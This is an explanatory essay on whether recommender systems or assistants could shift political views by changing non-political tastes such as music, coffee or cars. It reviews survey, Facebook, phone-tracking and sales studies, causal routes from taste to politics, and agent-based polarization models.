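# Can AI systems move political views through non-political lifestyle preferences?

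## The question, and three claims that are easily confused

In January 2004 the Club for Growth, an American group that campaigns for tax cuts, ran a television advertisement in Iowa against Howard Dean, then the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination. An announcer asks a married couple about Dean's proposal to raise their taxes by $1,900 a year. The husband starts with taxes and the size of government, then says Dean should take his "latte-drinking, sushi-eating, Volvo-driving" freak show back to Vermont. His wife adds body piercing and Hollywood to the list. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dean Is Targeted by Ad Campaign* (2004), the group's president, Steve Moore, wanted to show that Dean's support came from a cultural elite. Dean's campaign replied that northern Virginia, where Moore and many prominent Republicans lived, had far more sushi restaurants, Volvo dealerships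 and Starbucks outlets than all of Iowa. A reviewer for Fox News gave the advertisement one and a half stars out of four for effectiveness and thought it might rally liberal Democrats to Dean.

The joke depended on viewers already connecting lattes with liberals. It leaves open whether getting an Iowan to drink lattes, or to listen to other music, would shift that Iowan's vote. The question now matters in practice because software picks much of what people watch and hear, and advises them on what to cook, buy and do. If changing people's tastes changes their politics, a company could shift votes without showing anyone a political message. It might do so by accident, and a check for political bias might miss it.

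### Terms and units

A lifestyle preference is a liking or habit in consumption, leisure or taste that has no stated political content, such as liking country music or fishing. Explicitly political content mentions parties, candidates, elections, policies or contested public issues. Partisanship is a person's attachment to a political party, usually the Democrats (on the left) or the Republicans (on the right) in the United States. It differs from ideology, which is a person's position between left and right, and from views on single issues. For example, a loyal Republican may want a higher minimum wage, and a film that changed her mind about wages would not necessarily change her loyalty to the party.

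A recommender system, such as the one behind YouTube's or TikTok's feed, is software that selects and ranks what a user sees, usually to raise a measure such as watch time. An assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. A neutrality audit tests whether a system favours one political side, typically with political questions.

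Researchers report the size of a link or an effect in several units. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. In *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, Mutz and Rao (2018) surveyed about 1,000 American coffee drinkers on what they would order in a coffee shop. Among liberals, 16% chose a latte, compared with 9% of conservatives, a gap of 7 percentage points. The same result can be described as liberals being nearly 80% more likely to choose a latte, which sounds like a larger difference, even though 84% of liberals chose something else.

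A correlation describes how two things tend to go together. It is usually measured from −1 to 1, where 0 means that high scores on one go with neither high nor low scores on the other. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and expressing effects in SDs makes them comparable across different scales. If opinions on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20 points, a film that moves the average viewer by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person at the exact middle past about 4 in every 100 others.

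### Three claims about one listener

Suppose that a woman of thirty, with no firm party loyalty, takes up country music.

The claim that taste goes with politics is about groups. Ipsos (2019), a polling company, found a gap of 15 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats in liking for country music, compared with 52 points for the Black Lives Matter movement and none for classic rock. The results depend on how the question is worded. Hypebot's *What the music you listen to says about your politics* (2024) reports a survey in which YouGov, another pollster, asked people for their single favourite genre. Country was the choice of 16% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats, but classic rock, which showed no gap in the Ipsos survey, was the choice of 30% of Republicans and only 15% of Democrats. On either measure, the new country listener has joined a group that leans Republican, but this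 doesn't show how she herself will vote or why the group leans that way.

If taste reveals politics, we should be able to guess people's politics from their taste, but a real difference between groups can still make for poor guesses. In a group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who matched the YouGov figures, country would be the favourite of 16 Republicans and 7 Democrats. Guessing "Republican" for each country fan would be right about 70% of the time. Guessing "Democrat" for the other 177 people would be right for only 93 of them. Overall, this rule would be right for 109 of the 200 people, compared with about 100 for coin tosses.

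Several tastes together can predict better. *What music genre preference can tell us about attitudes towards race* (Smith, 2024) describes four surveys in which about 2,000 participants in total rated ten music genres, five stereotypically white and five stereotypically Black. The pattern of ratings predicted white Americans' views on racial issues, though not on other political issues, and most participants did not think the study had anything to do with race. A non-political trait that stands in for political lean is called a proxy, and it need not affect what it predicts. If the woman started listening to country music because the radio in her new car was tuned to a country station, a program that reads her playlist will still rate her as more likely to lean Republican, even though her politics haven't changed.

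To claim that taste changes politics is to claim that the woman's politics end up different with the music than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe her both ways. The best substitute is an experiment that assigns the music at random, and a survey of who likes what is a weak one. Writers on the subject sometimes claim influence from survey evidence alone. *It's Not Only Rock and Roll* is subtitled *The Influence of Music Preferences on Political Attitudes*, but its evidence is a survey of 888 people in which musical taste predicted attitudes after controlling for demographic factors and partisanship. Influence would produce that result, but so would several other things. Brianna Mack and Teresa Martin of Ohio Wesleyan University were more careful. Hatcher (2024), in *Party Rocking*, describes their online survey of 588 people, in which a preference for country music went with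 Republican identification and Democrats tended to avoid the genre. Mack told Dolan (2024), in *Music preferences serve as markers of political affiliation*, that later research would have to determine whether the music influences the partisanship or the reverse.

### Three ways a correlation can arise

Musical taste and voting may have a common cause. Perhaps the woman moved to a small town where the radio plays country and most of the neighbours vote Republican, and living there changed both her taste and her politics. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor produces a link between two things that do not affect each other.

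Mutz and Rao thought it unlikely that drinking lattes makes people liberal or that being liberal compels people to order them, so they looked for a confounder. They tested four candidates one at a time: the number of Starbucks shops in a person's postal district, household income, sex, and nationalism, which they measured by agreement with statements such as that American culture is superior to others. If one of these factors explains the link, the link should disappear among people who are alike in that respect. The coefficient linking liberalism to latte drinking in their model was 0.08, and it stayed at 0.08 when they controlled for coffee shops, income or sex. It fell to 0.01 when they controlled for nationalism, and they concluded that conservatives avoid lattes because the word sounds foreign.

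The fall in the coefficient makes this result look more secure than it is. Nationalism may be a part of being conservative, or a consequence of it. In that case politics would still shape the taste, and the coefficient would fall in the same way. The nationalism test also included fewer people, 896 compared with 1,059.

Cases in which politics shapes taste are easier to document, because the politics sometimes changes on a known date. On 10 March 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, Natalie Maines of the country group the Dixie Chicks told a London audience that the group was ashamed that President George W. Bush came from Texas. Rossman (2004), in *Elites, Masses, and Media Blacklists*, compared how often 224 country stations and 136 soft-rock stations played the group before and after the news reached America. Airplay of the same songs fell most in states that had voted most heavily for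 Bush, and more on country stations than on soft-rock ones. Rossman attributes the drop to angry listeners. Many commentators blamed the big radio chains, but the biggest, Clear Channel, kept the group on the air more than small owners did. Airplay is only an indirect measure of what listeners like.

Car sales provide more direct evidence. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared counties with more and fewer Democratic voters before and after October 2022, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, completed his purchase of Twitter. They estimate that without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 67–83% more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025. Much weaker political signals seem to have little effect. Fischer (2023), in *Don't Judge an Album by Its Cover*, gave survey respondents an extreme political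 cue about the singer Jon Bon Jovi and found hardly any change in their opinion of him or his music. Fischer concludes that party reshapes taste only when the cues are strong, persistent and from many directions.

The remaining possibility is that taste shapes politics, and only in that case could someone change votes by changing tastes. If living in a small town explains both the woman's music and her vote, an app that fills her playlist with jazz doesn't change her town or her neighbours. If she likes the music because of her politics, the app changes only an effect of her politics. So even a very strong correlation doesn't show how much anyone could achieve by manipulating tastes. The patterns can also combine in one person's life. She might move to the town, hear the music, make friends at concerts, and then listen to more of it because people in her friends' party do.

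### Four routes from taste to politics

If a lifestyle preference changes someone's politics, it presumably does so through the activity itself, the people they meet through it, the messengers it leads them to trust, or what it symbolizes.

An activity can give a person new interests and experiences. Someone who buys an electric car acquires a stake in charging points and electric-car subsidies, and might come to favour a party that supports them. This is hard to prove, because Gillingham and colleagues also show that strongly Democratic counties bought more Teslas per registered vehicle throughout the period they studied. Many owners will have held their political views before they bought the car.

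Company links lifestyle to politics through other people. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015), in *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, found that demographic traits left much of the link between lifestyle and politics unexplained in a large American survey. Their explanation combines peer influence with homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Suppose the country fan joins a line-dancing evening, and two years later she and her friends there vote alike. They may have persuaded her, or she may have kept up with the ones whose views already suited her. Only repeated observation of the same people can separate the two, and it may find neither, as *Neither influence nor selection* did for political orientation and friendship in two studies of student networks.

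The messenger route depends on trust. Audiences can form a parasocial tie, a one-sided sense of friendship, with a singer or a creator (someone who builds a following by posting original material on social media). Trust that began with songs or recipes might then extend to politics. Maines's case fits this idea poorly. She had a large and devoted country audience, but within two weeks of her telling it what she thought of the president, her group had dropped off the country airplay chart. However, Rossman measured airplay, not opinions, so some fans may have quietly moved towards her view while others called radio stations.

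A taste can also signal a person's politics to others. Political scientists writing in Fortune (2026) report that Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to view the singer Taylor Swift positively, that the gap remains after accounting for age, gender and other demographic differences, and that liking or disliking her has become a way to signal one's politics. Such a signal displays politics that a person already has. For it to change someone's politics, other people would have to treat that person as a member of the party it suggests until the person came to identify with that party, and a survey of opinions about Swift cannot detect this. People do know that others read these signals, and some Tesla owners have added bumper stickers explaining that they bought the car before they knew about Musk.

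It is hard to say whether raw milk, which has not been heated to kill harmful bacteria, is a political subject. In the early 2000s the Californian dairyman Mark McAfee sold it to a private food club in Los Angeles whose members, he told ProPublica, included film stars and "crystal worshippers". Two decades later the journalist Marc Novicoff, quoted in The Week's *Unpasteurised milk and the American right*, called it a "conservative culture-war signal". Raw milk also fits several of these routes. A new drinker soon encounters the laws that restrict its sale. She may come to trust Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who defended raw milk as a presidential candidate and later, as health secretary, drank a toast with it in the White House. According to ProPublica, its promoters have also made it a symbol of freedom and defiance.

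Party and place overlap here too, since rural Americans are more likely both to be Republicans and to drink raw milk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Public Fails to Appreciate Risk of Consuming Raw Milk, Survey Finds* (2024) reports that 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans believe raw milk is less safe than pasteurised, as do 49% of city dwellers and 32% of rural people. Party and place each still predicted the belief when the centre's analysts controlled for the other.

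Videos praising raw milk drew millions of views in the spring of 2024. One that calls for an end to the federal ban on sales across state lines is explicitly political, while one in which a farmer praises the flavour is not, because it names no party, candidate or policy. Other videos tell parents that the health authorities cannot be trusted about milk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether those are explicitly political.

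The answer can also change while the video stays the same. According to NBC polls that Gillingham and colleagues cite, 21% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a positive view of Musk in August 2021. At that time, a review of a Tesla's range and boot space was just a car review. By March 2025 the figures were 4% and 75%, and some viewers would have taken the same review as a political statement.

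## How closely taste and leisure follow party

When researchers have measured the correlation between a single taste and politics, it has usually been about 0.1 or less. If 55 of 100 Republicans and 45 of 100 Democrats like camping, for example, the correlation between liking camping and party is 0.1. Someone who guessed that everyone in this group who likes camping is a Republican and everyone else is a Democrat would be right 55% of the time.

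For a rarer taste, a smaller gap produces the same correlation. In Mutz and Rao's survey, 16% of liberals and 9% of conservatives chose a latte, which would give a correlation of about 0.11 if the two groups were equal in size. If 2 of the 100 Democrats followed a certain singer and none of the Republicans did, the correlation would again be 0.1, yet the singer's whole audience would be Democratic. Describing the audience therefore gives a much more dramatic result than reporting the correlation, though both are accurate.

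### Surveys

The broadest survey evidence comes from the University of Chicago's General Social Survey. DellaPosta and colleagues drew on 22,572 correlations between pairs of its questions, using answers from 1972 to 2010. Liberals were more likely to enjoy new age music, blues, reggae and jazz, and conservatives to enjoy gospel and country. Conservatives were also more likely to feel that a child could produce modern art. Contrary to stereotype, liberals more often read horoscopes, even though conservatives more often thought that people trust too much in science and too little in faith.

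In a summary of the work, DellaPosta and colleagues count 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations, meaning ones so large that chance alone would seldom produce them. In a big survey, even a very small correlation can be significant. With 1,500 respondents, the threshold is about 0.05, which is the correlation when 52.5% of one side and 47.5% of the other share a taste. The count is therefore good evidence that the links are widespread, but not that they are strong. The survey questions also range from music to prayer, gun ownership, same-sex marriage and abortion, and the last two are contested public issues that divide liberals and conservatives almost by definition.

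The researchers found that most ideological differences in lifestyle could not be explained by birth cohort, schooling, sex, ethnicity and social class alone, though these factors may still account for half of such a difference. The finding is also limited to what the survey asked, which included little about the friends, co-workers and neighbours whose influence the researchers explored in a computer simulation.

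Political views can be linked to one taste but not to similar ones. In Mutz and Rao's latte survey, liberals and conservatives were equally likely to drink coffee, and regular brewed coffee was by far the most popular choice in both groups. The latte was the only specialty coffee for which they found a significant difference, so the survey would not have supported a similar stereotype about any other.

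Their explanation, nationalism, should also be interpreted with some care. They used it to test whether conservatives avoid lattes because they dislike globalization, but someone could think American culture is superior and still favour free trade.

### Facebook likes and phone records

In *What's Not to Like?* (2022), Praet, Guess and colleagues studied people's tastes through the Facebook pages they had publicly liked, rather than by asking them. They surveyed Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign and matched the answers of 1,230 people to their likes. The data covered 387,671 different pages, most of which had fewer than five fans in the sample, so the team analysed only the 5,155 pages with at least 30.

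For each page, they compared the mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives among its fans with the mix among everyone else. They measured the difference with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for complete separation. With only two political groups and a yes-or-no taste, V equals the absolute value of the correlation. The average was 0.22 for political pages, 0.18 for partisan news and 0.12 for pages about identity and religion. Television shows averaged 0.07, music 0.06 and sports 0.05, while food, shopping and cars each averaged 0.04.

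Even these low scores overstate the link a little. Cramér's V cannot be negative, so chance pushes it above zero. In a sample of about 1,000 people split into three groups, a page with no political lean would score nearly 0.04 on average. The typical food or car page is therefore hard to distinguish from a neutral one.

Praet and colleagues also scored each page by the average ideology of its fans. The score distributions for pages that liberals liked and pages that conservatives liked overlapped by 75% for lifestyle pages and by 15% for political ones. The lifestyle pages that divided people often had a political history. Chick-fil-A, a fast-food chain whose owner publicly opposed same-sex marriage, scored 0.17. Activists had organised a boycott of it in 2012, and its supporters had organised a counter-boycott. The ice-cream brand Ben & Jerry's, which campaigns for progressive causes, scored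 0.09. The Boston Red Sox baseball team scored 0.00.

Users who followed political news closely tended to like more one-sided lifestyle pages, and the sample was more interested in politics than the general public, so the team regards its figures as an upper limit. That may be right for popular pages, but the 5,155 pages account for only about a quarter of all likes. A page needs fairly broad appeal to get 30 fans in a sample this size, so a local gun range or vegan café would have missed the cutoff. The team found a very similar distribution of scores when it included the small pages, though a page with three fans can hardly have a reliable score.

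People may choose their likes partly for show, since their friends can see them, but this is less of a problem with data recorded by their phones. In *Lifestyle polarization on a college campus*, Talaifar, Jordan and colleagues tracked up to 1,229 students at one American university. For two weeks, an app on the students' phones recorded data such as location, movement and background noise. It also prompted them several times a day to report what they were doing, where and with whom.

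Talaifar and colleagues measured 61 behaviours and found that 18 correlated significantly with political orientation, compared with about three expected by chance. The average correlation with political orientation across all 61 was 0.05, the same as with gender, ethnicity or social class. Conservatives spent more time in fraternity and sorority houses, which was the strongest correlation (0.17), and were more often in noisy places (0.12). Liberals spent more time browsing the internet and social media (0.11). When the researchers controlled for gender, ethnicity and social class together, 15 significant correlations remained and the average did not change.

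Conservative students visited religious buildings more often (a correlation of 0.13), but among equally religious students the correlation fell to 0.01. The students were similar in age and education and lived in the same city, so they lacked many of the differences that separate Republicans from Democrats nationally. All these correlations are therefore probably smaller than they would be across the country.

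### One-sided audiences

Other data seem to show a much deeper divide. In *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022), Ruch, Zhang and Macy used the tool advertisers use to plan Facebook campaigns. In the spring of 2017, it still showed how many American users with a given interest Facebook had classed as liberal or conservative. They collected data on 299,327 interests and kept the 14,579 that had figures on ideology. They ignored moderates and scored each interest from −1 (an entirely liberal audience) to 1 (an entirely conservative one).

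A "Stop Illegal Immigration" interest and the radio host Rush Limbaugh were at the conservative end. The rapper Dej Loaf had the most liberal score, −0.979. By the researchers' formula, that means about 99% of her followers whom Facebook had classed as liberal or conservative were liberal. The singer Jazmine Sullivan came next, and all five of the most liberal interests were Black entertainers or celebrities.

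Ruch and colleagues attribute this to confounding. Black Americans tend to be liberal and are more likely than others to follow Black artists, so these artists have liberal audiences even if their music has nothing to do with politics. To correct for this, they compared each interest's followers with other Facebook users of the same race or ethnicity. If a singer's Black followers are as liberal as Black users in general, and the same goes for her white, Hispanic and Asian followers, her adjusted score is zero, however liberal or conservative her audience is overall. After this correction, Black artists no longer appeared among the most liberal interests. An electric concept car from Nissan ranked first, followed by the Democratic congressman Adam Schiff and Planned Parenthood, an organisation that provides abortions and other health care. Adjusting for education, age, gender or income instead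 left Black artists near the top.

This new ranking is more secure than the paper's headline claim that the adjustment reduced lifestyle politics by 27.36%. That number is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of scores before and after the adjustment, not a percentage reduction. The original score also doubles a difference between proportions, but the printed formula for the adjusted score does not, and this alone could cut a score in half. Of the ten most extreme interests after the adjustment for race, nine had scores 50–57% lower than before. It is therefore unclear how much of the political lean really disappears. The demographic data are imperfect too, because Facebook guesses many of its users' traits. The researchers cite a survey in which up to 27% of people disagreed with at least one label Facebook had given them.

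To check their method, the researchers used a question about rap music from the 1993 General Social Survey. Conservatives liked rap less, and this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for race. They treat this as confirmation, but the coefficient fell only from 0.086 to 0.069, so about four-fifths of the link remained. That fits the earlier finding by DellaPosta and colleagues that demographics leave a lot unexplained. The results of the two papers, both co-written by Michael Macy, are compatible because race can account for the most extreme audiences on Facebook while explaining much less of an ordinary difference in taste.

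Amazon's sales records offer a third kind of evidence. In *Millions of Co-purchases and Reviews Reveal the Spread of Polarization* (2022), Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra analysed data from 1996 to 2014, including 82.5 million customer reviews. The data don't show how customers vote, so the team started with 1,116 political books already labelled liberal or conservative and traced which other products customers had bought or reviewed along with them. A program then used these connections to label more products.

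To measure polarization, the team counted how many products in a category had links to both liberal and conservative items. They subtracted this count from the number expected if links were random, then divided the difference by the usual variation between random shuffles. Cultural products, which include books, scored 990, compared with 237 for entertainment and 137 for home products. The team concluded that cultural products are four times more polarized than any other segment.

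The scores don't support this. They measure how confidently one can rule out chance, and that confidence normally grows with the number of products in a category, even if the split stays equally deep. In the team's own check, gun-related products scored only 46, about a third of the score for home products, though few people would argue that home products divide Americans more than guns do. Culture also had an advantage, because all the items labelled at the start were books. Even so, only about 1% of the links from cultural products led to political items.

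The finding on car products has a similar problem. The paper describes them as the most strongly aligned of the main categories because 67% of their political links went to conservative items. But conservative items received about 65% of all links to political products in the network, so the figure for car products is barely above the overall share.

### Why the results differ

The choice of items strongly affects how wide the divide looks. Ruch, Zhang and Macy kept about 5% of the Facebook interests they had collected. Facebook had classed at least half of the followers of each one as liberal or conservative, so this selection makes the divide look wider. Praet and colleagues kept the most popular pages, which are likely to have mixed audiences, and this probably makes the divide look narrower.

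It also matters whether a study presents typical items or extreme ones. Any list of 14,579 scores will have some extreme ones at either end. In the same data, the average interest scored −0.064, close to neutral, and about two-thirds of interests had an audience that was between 27% and 67% conservative. Many of these audiences lean one way, but hardly any lean as far as Dej Loaf's. Averages can also mislead by hiding outliers, as the score of 0.04 for food pages does with Chick-fil-A.

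Third, the studies differ in whether they use totals or individual records. Ruch and colleagues had only totals for each interest. Totals can show that nearly all of a singer's politically classified followers are liberal, but not whether most liberals have ever heard of her. Praet and colleagues had individual records, so their measure also accounts for the liberals who did not like a page. The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same facts, as in the example of the singer with two Democratic fans.

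Whether to adjust for demographics depends on the question. The unadjusted figure is more useful to a campaign that wants to find liberals, which doesn't need to know why Jazmine Sullivan's followers are liberal. For someone who hopes to change people's politics through playlists, the adjusted figure is a better starting point, although friends, neighbourhood or the effect of politics on taste could still explain the remaining association.

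### How large people think the gap is

Talaifar and colleagues also asked 156 other students at the university whether liberals or conservatives were more likely to do each of the 61 behaviours, or whether there was no difference. *Liberals and conservatives live differently* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the students were wrong about three out of every four behaviours. They would have done better by choosing among the three answers at random. A student who always answered "no difference" would have been right for about 70% of the behaviours, since 43 of them had no significant link to politics.

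Most of the errors were beliefs in differences that the phone data did not show, such as conservatives commuting more. A few of these differences may exist but be too small for a study of this size to detect. Talaifar and colleagues found that the students judged leisure fairly well, and the real differences were most pronounced there. Across all 61 behaviours, however, the differences the students perceived had no reliable relation to the actual ones. Individuals judged between 8% and 72% of the behaviours correctly.

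People also struggle to guess a stranger's politics from the contents of their refrigerator. In their Facebook paper, Ruch and colleagues describe a 2020 New York Times quiz in which readers looked at photographs of open refrigerators and guessed whether the owners supported Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Across 4.3 million guesses, readers were right 52% of the time.

Praet and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate how closely tastes follow party because they generalise from vivid cases like Chick-fil-A. The exaggeration could itself matter if tastes affect politics as symbols. People who meet a latte drinker respond to what they believe about latte drinkers, and that belief can be strong even though the correlation between taste and party is weak.

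### Other countries and change over time

Nearly all of these measurements come from the United States, where two parties divide most of the vote. *Predictive modeling to study lifestyle politics with Facebook likes* (2021), a University of Antwerp study, combined survey answers and Facebook likes from more than 6,500 people in Belgium, which has many parties. The researchers found that likes for non-political pages were informative about political preference, and they used these likes to describe each party's voters by their interests and cultural tastes. So the link doesn't depend on a two-party system. It may still be weak for any single taste, because the researchers could draw on many likes at once.

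It is harder to tell whether the links are growing, because the American studies above either captured one period or pooled many years. Liberals and conservatives have moved further apart on some of the attitudes behind particular tastes. Mutz and Rao cite surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, on whether globalization is mostly good for the United States. The gap between liberals and conservatives grew from 7 percentage points in 2004 to 30 in 2017. If nationalism puts conservatives off lattes, the latte gap may have grown too, but the coffee survey took place only once, in 2014.

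Individual tastes can also become political within a few years. In 2016, the basketball player LeBron James had fans across the political spectrum and scored only 0.04 in the Facebook data. Praet and colleagues suspect that this changed after he criticised President Trump. But a few such cases, including the reversal in opinions about Elon Musk, do not show that the average taste has become more partisan.

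More recent evidence of a trend comes from college choice. Drawing on four decades of surveys of first-year students, *Political Views and College Choices in a Polarized America* (Acton, Cook and Ugalde, 2025) found that the student bodies of American colleges became more politically polarized, and that sorting by demographic, economic or academic background did not fully explain the change. When choosing between hypothetical colleges, students would on average pay up to $2,617 (12.5%) more for one where the share of people with opposing views was 10 percentage points lower. This preference is about company rather than music or food, but students pick up habits from the people around them. If they increasingly choose colleges by politics, the tastes popular on each campus could come to follow party too.

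## How a taste becomes partisan

On a campus where students copy their friends, almost any habit could come to correlate with party, even one unrelated to politics. DellaPosta and colleagues built a computer simulation to see whether copying alone could produce stereotypes like those in the General Social Survey.

### A world of people who copy their friends

The simulated people, called agents, have fixed traits that stand for demographic background and changeable ones that stand for political opinions and tastes. They interact repeatedly with their neighbours. The more two agents have in common, the more likely they are to interact, and interacting makes them more alike. No rule in the program links a particular taste to particular politics.

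Opinions with no intrinsic connection still became aligned across the population. When the researchers let background influence opinions, even a tiny effect grew into a deep divide.

Suppose rural agents start out very slightly more conservative and fonder of country music than urban agents. They talk mostly to each other because they share a background, so they hear a little more praise for country music and conservative ideas than urban agents do. Each conversation makes them more alike, which leads them to listen to each other more and to urban agents less. After enough rounds, an agent's taste in music predicts its politics well.

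DellaPosta and colleagues used a variant of a model by Andreas Flache and Michael Macy. *Paths to Polarization* (Turner and Smaldino, 2018) gives the equations for Flache and Macy's model, which are simple enough to work through by hand. Every trait has a score from −1 to 1. In the example below, 1 stands for a rural background, very conservative politics or a love of country music, and −1 for the opposite.

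| | Background (fixed) | Politics | Country music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cal | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Ana knows both Ben and Cal. Her distance from each is the average difference between her scores and theirs. For Ben it is (0 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.2, and for Cal it is (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.867. She weights each of them by 1 minus the distance, so Ben gets 0.8 and Cal gets 0.133.

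To update her politics, Ana multiplies each friend's weight by the gap between that friend's score and her own. She adds the results and divides by twice the number of friends: (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.133 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.083. The same calculation for music gives (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.133 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.017. (The full rule also makes strong opinions harder to change, but this doesn't affect Ana because she starts at 0.) She is now slightly conservative and slightly fond of country music. If she had weighted both friends equally, their influences would have cancelled out and she would have stayed at 0.

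If Ben and Cal stay as they are, Ben's weight rises to 0.83 in the next round and Cal's falls to 0.10. Once Ana's politics and music scores add up to more than 0.4, her distance from Cal exceeds 1 and his weight becomes negative. From then on she moves away from him, becoming more conservative and fonder of country music because he is neither.

The direction of the link depends on chance differences in the starting scores. If Ben had slightly disliked country music and Cal had slightly liked it, Ana would have become just as conservative but ended the round at −0.017 on music. Many rounds of this would produce the stereotype that conservatives hate country music. *A Structural Learning Model of Cultural Polarization* describes a version with 100 agents and ten traits with random starting values. When the agents polarize completely, all 45 pairs of traits become highly correlated, and which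 traits go together is arbitrary.

Other models produce similar results. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a philosophy paper on how beliefs cluster, reports that traits become correlated in models where several traits together determine who influences whom.

In this example, an outsider who changes one taste has little effect on Ana's politics. If an app had made her a devoted country fan, with a score of 1, before the round began, her politics would have moved by 0.092 instead of 0.083. Music is only one of three traits that determine whom she listens to, and its effect would be smaller still if she compared thirty traits.

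Even this small effect depends on a doubtful assumption. Turner and Smaldino consider the evidence quite strong that similar people influence each other more, but find it less clear that agreement on some topics gives people influence on unrelated ones. The model averages agreement across all topics, so Ben's fondness for a song makes him more persuasive about taxes with people who share it. If real people listen to Ben about music but ignore him on taxes, sharing his tastes won't lead them to adopt his politics.

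The simulation shows that copying could have produced the American pattern, but not that it did. Its results also vary a lot. When Turner and Smaldino ran the earlier model 100 times with different random starts, the initial level of polarization explained only about 14% of the variation in the final level. Even runs with identical starting conditions ended differently, because agents updated their opinions in different orders. Someone who nudged one taste in such a model could not predict the effect.

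In these models, contact between distant groups increased polarization because it exposed people to others different enough to repel them. Tech Policy Press' *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division* describes Petter Törnberg's model, in which digital media have this effect and draw even cultural preferences into a single partisan divide. Using 44 years of General Social Survey data, DellaPosta's *Pluralistic Collapse* (2020) finds that political alignments have taken in a wider range of opinions, which it compares to a spreading oil spill. This could happen because friends copy each other or because politicians keep taking sides on new subjects.

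### Learning what goes together

People can also learn that country music is "for" conservatives without having any conservative friends. Goldberg and Stein (2018), in *Beyond Social Contagion*, propose that people pick up from one another a perception of which beliefs and behaviours are compatible, a process they call associative diffusion. Someone who hears country music coming from a car with a Republican bumper sticker may come to associate the two, and might then adjust a preference that no longer seems to fit.

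This explains how the same information can push people in opposite directions. A conservative who learns that country music is associated with conservatives may try it, while a liberal may stop listening to it. In Goldberg and Stein's simulation, cultural differences emerge even when everyone can observe everyone else, so the theory doesn't require separate rural and urban social circles.

They also argue that tightly clustered networks hinder the spread of culture, which contradicts a long line of research. DellaPosta and Davoodi (2021) re-examined that claim in *The Complexity of Associative Diffusion*. The basic idea that people learn associations doesn't depend on the claim about networks.

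The phone study of students by Talaifar and colleagues offers mixed support. If beliefs about which behaviours go with which politics strongly guided what people do, the behaviours that students thought of as conservative should have been more common among conservatives. Overall, they were not. But the students judged leisure activities more accurately, so these associations may matter more for activities that people choose freely and others can see.

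The theory suggests that changing politics through taste requires changing what the taste means. In *Beyond social networks* (2018), a Stanford University article, Goldberg gives the example of smoking. It took decades of public campaigns for people to stop seeing cigarettes as rebellious and start seeing them as unhealthy. An app that plays country songs to one woman doesn't change what the songs mean. If she notices a mismatch between the music and her politics, she can resolve it by changing either one, or by deciding that the two go together. A committed Democrat would probably find it easier to drop the music. A change in politics is more plausible if she has no firm party loyalty, because she has less attachment to her current views.

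### Dropping a taste that the other side adopts

Some tastes become partisan because people abandon them. Berger and Heath (2008, *Who Drives Divergence?*) sold yellow charity wristbands to students in one college dormitory and then to students in a nearby dormitory known as geeky. About a third of the original wearers stopped wearing theirs. The drop was much smaller in a dormitory across campus, where students were less likely to be mistaken for the geeks. Boredom would have affected both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

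This is better causal evidence than any survey of tastes, but it concerns a visible object and a rivalry between neighbours. Party affiliation may have a weaker effect. When Fischer gave people an extreme political cue about Jon Bon Jovi, their opinion of his music hardly changed. They could keep that opinion private, unlike the wristbands, which everyone could see.

If identity signalling is strong, an outside attempt to change people's tastes can backfire. A company that made country music popular among liberals might drive some conservatives away from it. The audience would then look more liberal even though nobody had changed their vote.

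### Leaders and events

Copying and learned associations should usually take time to spread, but some tastes become partisan in weeks. In April 2023, the beer brand Bud Light sent a personalised can to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender creator, who showed it on Instagram. Conservatives called for a boycott. By early summer, Modelo Especial had overtaken Bud Light as the best-selling beer in American shops.

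Before the boycott, Bud Light was the country's most popular beer, so its drinkers almost certainly came from both parties. Publicity explains the sudden fall in sales much better than friends gradually copying each other, although copying and signalling may have helped the boycott spread. The Tesla sales described earlier also fit this pattern, with the political association coming from Elon Musk.

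Leaders can also change what their own supporters think. When President Nixon introduced wage and price controls in 1971, an unusual step for a Republican, ordinary Republicans sharply reversed their position. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) cites this example from the political scientist John Zaller.

In these cases, politics shaped what people bought or thought. The people who stopped buying Bud Light acted on views they already held, and giving them the beer would not have changed those views. An outsider who wanted to make a taste partisan would do better to recruit a famous politician than to promote the taste, but this would mainly change which group of voters has the taste.

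### Shared values

A simpler explanation is that the same values lead people to both a taste and a party. The best evidence is Mutz and Rao's latte survey, in which nationalism accounted for most of the gap in latte preference between liberals and conservatives. Mutz and Rao point out that an aversion to foreign-sounding products is an odd reason to avoid lattes, since lattes benefit American dairy farmers.

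DellaPosta and colleagues doubted that values could explain lifestyle politics in general. They argued that a liking for foreign things might explain why liberals favor lattes and Volvos, but not why they are interested in home-grown New Age spirituality. They also thought it hopeless to invent a separate explanation for each of the 14,436 significant correlations they had counted.

The second objection is weaker than the first, because one value can affect many tastes. Religious belief alone could explain prayer, a taste for gospel music and opposition to divorce. And if many of the correlations are tiny, they may not each need a specific explanation. The first objection shows that no single value explains every taste, though several values together might.

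If values cause both tastes and votes, giving a nationalist a taste for lattes would change neither her nationalism nor her vote. Her vote would change only if something changed her nationalism. A long stay in Italy might do that, for example, but any taste for lattes she picked up there would be a side effect.

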